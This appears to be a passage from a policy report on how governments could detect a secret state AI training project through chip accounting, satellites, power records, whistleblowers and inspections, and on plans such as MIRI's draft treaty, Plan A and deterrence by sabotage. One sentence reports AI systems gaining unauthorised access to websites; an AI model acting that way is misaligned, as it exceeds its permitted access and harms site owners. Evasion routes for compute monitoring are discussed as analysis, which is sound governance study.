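| Not traced to a particular company | 4.5 million |
| Part of these attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| Part with other owners, some of them small known firms | 3.36 million |
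| Likely to remain after further tracing | About 1 million |

*How to Catch a GPU* treats the last figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster that big could exist only if one owner had obtained every missing chip and connected them all. It would draw about 1,000 MW, as much as a large power station produces. The missing chips are more likely to be scattered among universities and small companies, sitting in warehouses, or broken.

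Some of the untraced chips may never have existed, because the production total is also an estimate. If it is about 5% too high, the gap disappears. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with material unaccounted for. If the number of chips made and the number traced each have a standard error of 3%, and the errors are independent, a gap of one million chips is only about 1.2 standard deviations from zero. The IAEA usually treats a gap as suspicious only if it exceeds two or three standard deviations.

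The limit also covers only chips without a known owner. A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known, and a government could order a well-known company to lend it chips. Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or roughly three million. It searched only for large sites, found candidates in public sources and earlier research, and confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. A wider search would find more, but an agreement would probably have to require owners to declare where their chips are.

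China also makes some AI chips, and foreigners have less access to its factories' records. The think tank IFP estimates Chinese output at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. These shares are small, but a secret project might need only a small share of the world's chips.

### What smuggling shows

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved many there anyway. Nobody has a full count, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that the total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a 90% interval), with a median of 660,000.

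Indictments and press reports contain evidence of nearly 300,000 of these. That is a little under half of the trade if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the top of the range is right. The range is so wide because no one can directly measure what share of the trade has been detected.

Trade records give firmer evidence. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 440 chips. An accuser could show such records to a sceptical government, but they cover well under 1% of the trade that Epoch AI estimates.

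Smuggled chips are weak evidence of a secret training programme, because ordinary Chinese companies also want chips that they cannot buy legally. The smuggling matters more for judging whether chips can be counted reliably. If several hundred thousand H100-equivalents reached China despite US export controls, the parties to a new agreement could not assume that their initial count of chips was complete.

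### What satellites can detect

Cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a data centre. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled plant. Few buildings that size have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Infrared images can also show that a site is giving off heat and is therefore probably in use, but not what it is computing.

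*How to Catch a GPU* takes 10 MW as the threshold above which satellites reliably find data centres. This threshold rests on one study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies have sharper images and may do better, but none of the sites in the sample is known to have been concealed, and a concealed site would be harder to find.

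Whether a 10 MW threshold is good enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Most proposals limit the total arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. Four proposals in the paper set a strict limit, one at $10^{24}$ operations, one at $10^{25}$ and two at $10^{27}$. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each limit if an H100-equivalent can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and training uses 40% of that.

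| Chips on site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach $10^{24}$ | Time to reach $10^{25}$ | Time to reach $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Satellites work well for enforcing a limit of $10^{27}$, because a site small enough to escape detection would take years to reach it. They are poorly suited to a limit of $10^{24}$, which a site using a tenth of the power needed for detection could pass in a month. The proposal with that lower limit therefore calls for monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100 chips. No satellite could find groups that small, so the proposal would have to rely on counting chips.

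Satellites also find many data centres that house no secret project. The intelligence company Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* describes a Chinese network of more than 250 AI data centres. Finding another would not be surprising, and a satellite image of it would not show whether a secret project was running inside.

The existence of a huge military complex is weak evidence of a secret AI programme. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggested that such a complex near Beijing might hide data centres for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. He acknowledged that the site was probably a protected command centre and that there was no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He added that a government with a secret programme would try to hide the evidence. That is true,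 but it applies to every large closed site in China, so it does not make this one more suspicious.

### Following the electricity

Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's use stays almost constant. But smelters, paper mills, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

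Smaller sites are far more numerous. One estimate cited by *How to Catch a GPU* puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at 335 to 1,325 (a 70% interval, and probably too low). Above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could check every site above 10 MW, but if they included sites down to 0.1 MW, they would need some other reason to suspect a site before inspecting it.

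Governments do not normally have access to a rival's electricity records. An agreement could require electricity companies to share them, but the suspected state may own those companies. The records would therefore be most useful where inspectors could check them against independent evidence, such as power lines visible in satellite images.

Power measurements at a known data centre can help inspectors check whether the operator has declared all its work. Suppose inspectors estimate from these measurements that 10,000 H100-equivalents ran at 40% of their capacity for 90 days. The chips would have performed about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the declared work adds up to only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, about a fifth is unexplained. But the gap would disappear if the chips had run at 32%, so inspectors would need to know how efficiently each kind of work uses the hardware. Baker and colleagues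 list this as an unsolved research problem.

### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use external devices that would intercept the data passing between chips or measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical methods could still be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. With relatively little preparation, governments could start using the methods that depend on people. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

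An informant can tell a government what a building is for. According to the paper, a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 87%. With 50 people, it falls to 39%. With 200 people who each have a 0.1% chance, it is 18%.

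The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high, since a government would choose staff for their loyalty and might punish their families. Biopreparat was a large organisation, but Western governments did not learn its purpose until one of its directors defected in 1989. A whistleblower also has to reach someone who will listen, and no international body is currently responsible for receiving such reports about AI.

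A state can use national intelligence without an agreement, but other governments cannot easily check the results. Chip sales records and satellite images are less sensitive than an informant's name, so they may be more useful for persuading other countries even when they prove less.

### What inspectors could find

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, six of which would allow challenge inspections. Inspectors who entered a suspected site could recognise AI chips easily enough, but it would be much harder to find out what the chips had been used for. Unlike work with uranium, a training run leaves no residue for inspectors to sample, and its results are data.

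One answer is to make operators keep records that inspectors can test. The developer declares the code and data it used and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors then repeat a short stretch of the training on chips they trust to check whether the result matches. This can expose a false declaration, but not undeclared work. An agreement could address this gap by banning unregistered clusters outright. Inspectors would then only have to find the chips, not prove how anyone had used them.

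A state may also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation, or presume that the state is hiding a violation. As with Iran, that presumption would be unsafe, because innocent states would also want to protect the commercial and military secrets in their data centres. They therefore strongly emphasise methods that check how chips are used without exposing models, data or code. If such methods worked, an innocent state would have less reason to refuse, and a refusal would be better evidence of cheating.

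### How much could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to estimate how much computing power a state could keep out of an agreement. The estimate appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Brendan Halstead led the modelling of covert projects, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

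In the model, China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal, while the United States competently carries out the policies in the plan. The model estimates that China could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2029, so the interval would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The project's median is about 1.5 million.

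Those figures leave out the chance that the United States finds the hidden chips later. In the meantime, American analysts might still have seen odd purchases or an unexplained building and suspected a programme, but without proof that would convince other governments. Even the lower end of the range is 20 times the number of H100-equivalents in a 10 MW site today, though more efficient chips would need less power by 2029.

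One branch of the scenario gives the secret project hidden chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, while the rest of the world uses the equivalent of roughly 100 million for AI research and development. The modellers argue that computing power largely determines how fast AI improves, so a project with one two-hundredth as much would advance very slowly. It could still benefit from better algorithms leaked from elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says a secret project would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself.

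The same summary says that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. This is roughly the cautious end of the estimate, but the estimate's 80% interval still leaves about a one-in-ten chance that a state could hide more than 1.4%. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports a related claim that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. A state could still leave some of those chips out of its declaration, and only inspection would reveal the omission.

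Public sources leave about a million of today's 20.2 million chips, or 5%, untraced, which is several times the model's upper figure. The two numbers are compatible because the model assumes that the American government has acted to tighten the count, using powers and information that outside researchers lack. The estimate therefore depends heavily on American competence. The model also has no record of secret AI programmes to draw on, and the team that built it reports differing intuitions and remains very uncertain. Foreign governments missed the scale of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, which is a reason to plan for an amount above the model's interval.

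### When training needs fewer chips

Every physical method of detection works less well as training needs less hardware. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, and newer chips perform more operations for each unit of power. If each trend halved the power a project needs every year, together they would cut it to a quarter each year, and a project that needs 100 MW today would fall to the 10 MW detection threshold in about 20 months. These rates are only illustrative, but *How to Catch a GPU* also predicts that the search for hidden sites will fail before other kinds of control.

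Developers may also be able to split training across several sites. Chips normally exchange results so often during training that they need very fast connections, which is a reason to put them in one building. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic. He pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by watching large data centres. If several smaller sites could do the same work, each might fall below the detection threshold.

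Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and that even this run used specialised AI chips. It adds that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could recruit in secret. This is a good answer to fears about phones and home computers, but a weaker one to Clark's concern, because a state that already controlled ten medium-sized data centres would have better network connections and more money than the groups that have tried decentralised training so far.

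Chip accounting works better than satellites in that case, because moving chips to different buildings does not change their number. If inspectors also followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began, and a hidden project could not replace chips that failed. Yet two of the eight proposals include no measure for finding chips that are already hidden.

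A discovery that made powerful AI possible on a few hundred chips would also make chip accounting ineffective. In the discussion after the release of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find such an algorithm, and that governments should therefore restrict what they may publish. Another thought such a discovery unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having large amounts of computing power. A third saw a problem with the proposed restrictions, because if the American and Chinese governments shared the secret, each could run the new system without the other knowing.

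The AI Futures Project's main reply is that openly monitored projects would have the same algorithms and far more chips, so a secret project would stay behind. This helps if the danger is that one country gains a military lead over another, but not if a system above a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, because a slow project can still reach that level.

Much research into better algorithms needs few chips, so an agreement limiting research would have to monitor researchers as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying such limits. Of the eight broader proposals, only two would monitor where AI researchers work. A specialist who leaves a well-known laboratory and stops publishing may have joined a secret project, but may also have retired or joined a company that keeps its research private.

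## 2025 to 2026: Plans for a suspected secret AI project

A government might suspect a secret AI project because of untraced chips, a plain building with large cooling towers, or a researcher who has stopped publishing, but none of these would prove that the project exists. Three published plans suggest what governments could do in that situation.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to stop anyone building AI that is far better than people at all mental work. MIRI, an American non-profit, expects such AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the agreement at the centre of its *AI 2040* scenario, would let development continue under joint American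 and Chinese monitoring. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unregistered chips, or training above a fixed limit | Undeclared chips, or a breakdown of the agreement | A rival's bid to dominate through AI |
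| Evidence | Chip registers, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Audits of declared sites and a count of all chips | Whatever the threatened state's own spies can find |
| Steps | Inspection, diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | Keep open projects ahead, and destroy the newest chips if the deal fails | Covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then physical attack |
| Who decides | The United States and China together on inspections | Each government, using a switch over the other's newest chips | Each state alone |

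### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ operations, slightly less than developers used to train some near-leading models in 2025. A run of more than $10^{22}$ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

Each member would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s to a declared site and hand over a register of them. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

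Under MIRI's rule, unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would have to prove that the training took place but not its purpose. In 2007, President Bush would not attack Syria's reactor because American agencies could not confidently link it to a weapons programme. Under a similar rule for reactors, the reactor alone would have established a violation. But an operator who exceeded the training limits by miscounting would also be presumed to be building superintelligence, so governments would still need to match their response to the size of the breach.

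If inspectors could not tell what the chips at a declared site were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off until inspectors could. Governments can take this step on weak evidence because it is easy to reverse. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, idling 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million.

The treaty is weaker against a hidden site. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve challenge inspections. Its general voting rule requires both countries to agree before it acts. Under that rule, either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the convention's council votes to stop it. A similar rule would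 suit the AI treaty better.

Members would first respond to a confirmed violator with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Gathering chips at declared sites would make them easier to disable, but would not help against chips a state had kept elsewhere.

A fixed limit also becomes less protective over time. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model trained at the limit would match one that takes $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal much of any secret work.

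They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and propose building up to it in stages. For example, members might declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within ten days, and sites with more than 10,000 within the following thirty. This would help inspectors, who could start with the sites that are easiest to find, but it would give a member that cheats more time to hide the smaller ones.

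### Plan A's answer to hidden chips

Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres open to inspection by each other's auditors. The plan assumes that both governments will cheat if they can, and that some chips will stay hidden.

The plan protects against a secret project mainly by keeping the open projects ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would raise the permitted level of AI ability together, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems for safety research. They would aim to finish before a secret project could catch up. The plan's modellers think catching up would take more than a decade.

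Governments could follow this course without proving that a secret project existed. But if there was none, they would have hurried for no reason and left themselves less time to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and say that relying on AI systems to solve the safety problem is an irresponsible gamble.

Plan A also includes measures in case the agreement collapses. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes switches that would let each side destroy the chips the other had added since the deal. The two countries might also build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a world war.

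Neither measure would affect hidden chips, so using either to punish a secret project could help that project. In one branch of the scenario, the open projects have 200 times as much computing power as the secret one. If the two governments destroyed 90% of the open projects' chips, that lead would shrink to 20-fold. The switches make more sense as a deterrent to openly abandoning the agreement.

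In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes supporters' description of Plan A as an agreement that works even if neither side trusts the other. Friedman argues that each government would have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the bodies that settle disputes and the other government's first declaration of its chips. Each would also have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, essential work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

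The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction, so the unfinished work does not refute it. Officials would still have to interpret an incomplete count. If they expected 200 million chips and auditors found 197 million, the missing three million might be hidden or broken, or the estimate might have been wrong.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making an aggressive bid for dominance would try to stop the project. It might begin by secretly sabotaging a model's training, then use malware against the data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that AI projects are so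 easy to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual sabotage may be the default, and cites the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. It adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

One objection is that nobody has defined the line a state must not cross. Every leading developer is trying to build more capable AI, so a rival could describe almost any large project as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states should agree on which projects are acceptable, and they treat AI that improves itself with little human help as an especially clear danger. Such an agreement would narrow the dispute, but companies automate their research gradually, so two governments could still disagree in good faith about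 whether a project had crossed the line.

Critics also doubt that states could learn enough about their rivals' AI projects. Satellites cannot photograph a better training method, and other states might learn of one only after the new model was in use. The paper proposes relying on espionage and on inspections in which an AI system examines a site and reports only whether it complies. Such inspections need the consent of the inspected state, so they would help more with known projects than with secret ones. Debs and Monteiro's theory of preventive war suggests that, if information stays poor, a state might attack without any evidence of a secret project.

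A false alarm could start a conflict. Suppose a government must be at least 20% sure that a project is dangerous to justify covert sabotage, and at least 80% sure to justify a missile strike. At 50%, it could justify sabotage but not a strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible and leave only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. In this example, the government would then have no justified way to interfere until it was 80% sure, and its only option at that point would be a missile strike.

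The target could also mistake ordinary faults for sabotage, because large training runs often break down on their own. If a project has ten serious faults a year and sabotage causes one more, a nervous government may blame its rival for several of the eleven.

To limit these dangers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities. An attack on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, which would reduce the harm from a mistaken strike but might also make governments more willing to attack.

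In a 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best option available. Deterrence has a clear advantage over a race because it slows both sides down. Less encouragingly, Iran raised its uranium enrichment level soon after an explosion at Natanz.

### What governments could build first

Governments can reduce their reliance on guesswork before they sign an agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, Harack (2025) argues that research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper to verify and less risky to security. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which is a reason to start with data centres.

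Some of the equipment would take years to develop. The table combines estimates from Astral Codex Ten and from Scher and colleagues, who drew partly on a 2024 study of chip security.

| Preparation | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Locate the largest data centres | Days or weeks |
| Develop basic security features for chips | Months |
| Develop monitoring equipment for Plan A's data centres | 1–2 years |
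| Develop chip features that could resist secret tampering by a capable state | 2–5 years |
| Then add these features to existing chips, if governments know where the chips are | 1–2 years |
| Or produce new chips that contain them | About 4 years |

By these figures, chips that could resist a state would take three to nine years to develop. A government that waited for a suspicious sign before starting work on them would probably be too late. An agreement signed now would have to rely on inspectors at the sites.

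*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost of Plan A's verification hardware at less than $10 billion. Suppose the hardware costs $5 billion and would be worth $100 billion if governments came to need it. They would pay the $5 billion whether or not they needed it, so the investment is worthwhile if the chance of needing the hardware is above 5%.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes one possible device. Taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would calculate a short code, called a hash, from the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash, and if the operator had changed the data, its hash would not match the recorded one. A separate facility would check the data while protecting the operator's secrets. The data centre would also need a gateway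 to remove messages hidden in the timing of signals.

Auditors would need to check only a sample of computing jobs. If they checked one in 1,000 at random and a forbidden project needed 3,000 jobs, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the project's jobs. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such a system does not have to be perfect, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret will hold back if the risk of exposure is high enough and the consequences are serious enough.

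A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that the checks work only if a failed check means cheating. Chips can give slightly different results when they do the same calculation in a different order. If that made one in 100,000 checks of honest work fail, auditors running a million checks a day would get ten false alarms a day. The reader also expects training to be harder to check than running finished models, because each training step depends on the one before.

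The United States and China could measure these errors at a jointly monitored data centre. The centre would run ordinary commercial work while each side tried to hide forbidden training from the other's monitors. The exercise would give them the error rates that BioWatch never had. Like the test-ban exercise in Jordan, it would show much less about how an unwilling government would behave.

### The US–China incident channel

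Governments have done far less than any of these plans propose. At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

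The two leaders did not publicly say what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI system gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. OpenAI's systems had recently done this to the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. He said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to notify each other.

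Progress has been slow. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials would settle the details in the following days, but by late November there was no public sign of the channel operating. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

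A government could use the channel to ask privately about a suspicious site, as Britain and the United States asked Gorbachev about biological weapons in 1990. A government hiding a project would probably deny it, and the channel includes no right to inspect. The channel may be more useful for preventing false alarms. If an American AI system attacked a Chinese network by accident, officials could explain what had happened before Beijing concluded that it was sabotage.

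Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. This may slow a Chinese project, but it could also make one harder to detect, because a company that switched from renting chips abroad to using smuggled chips at home would no longer leave records with a foreign data centre operator.

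Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If he is right, governments will have to rely on their own intelligence, export controls, diplomacy and advance preparations to deal with a suspected project.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

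Large AI projects, like nuclear programmes, need scarce equipment from a few suppliers. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check. The lesson from Iraq and Iran, to track equipment from the factory onwards, therefore applies to AI too. But this tracking will become less useful as training needs fewer chips, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has barely changed.

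Nuclear technology and AI also both have civilian uses. MIRI's treaty copies the nuclear bargain, in which a state may use the technology if it accepts inspection. But a data centre that trains a secret model can also serve businesses and hospitals, so bombing it could harm people well beyond the site. Israel's bombing of an isolated Syrian reactor didn't cut off anybody's electricity.

Planning around warning time works less well for AI. Inspectors may be able to count an AI project's chips, as they once counted Iran's centrifuges, but nobody knows how much work remains before a system becomes dangerous. Even if someone did, a new method could suddenly reduce that work. The 2015 agreement with Iran could allow about three months for disputes, but some large training runs finish within that time.

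The Syrian case is also a poor guide to when a government should act. Israel could wait for photographs from inside the building because destroying the reactor would still stop the work. A finished AI model is a set of numbers that its owner can copy. A trillion of them, at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive, so a strike after training might destroy the building and leave the model intact. The owner would still need chips to run it, so rivals would keep some influence. But rivals would do better to intervene during training, when the evidence is likely to be weaker.

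AI treaties would have to limit the number of operations used in training because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can say roughly how much uranium makes a bomb. States have accepted approximate limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although no particular danger began at that size. A limit on training operations is better than a vague ban on dangerous projects, provided that governments revise it as training methods improve.

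The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in use, and decades of disputes to learn from. An AI inspectorate would begin with no experienced inspectors and no record of how often its methods raised false alarms. Regular visits to sites that nobody suspects would help it build that record.

Some researchers reject the nuclear comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that the knowledge needed to build it is already too widespread to contain. They want governments to focus on making society more resilient to misuse, for example through better computer security. On this view, searching for secret projects would waste money and give governments too much power.

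Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be much cheaper than any defence against them, as with biological weapons, and that defences may arrive too late. Better computer security is worth having in either case, and governments can start on it without evidence about what a rival is doing, while they argue about the rest.

Friedman makes the more political objection that even perfect verification could not give two states a reason to stay in an agreement as their leaders and relative power changed. The Iran nuclear agreement supports his argument, since the United States left it while Iran was keeping to its main limits.

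Governments also disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, whereas they had seen what happened to Hiroshima before they negotiated over nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump described superintelligence as almost entirely positive and said the United States would oppose any "globalist" attempt to regulate it. A president who takes that view may respond to news of a rival's secret project by ordering a larger one.
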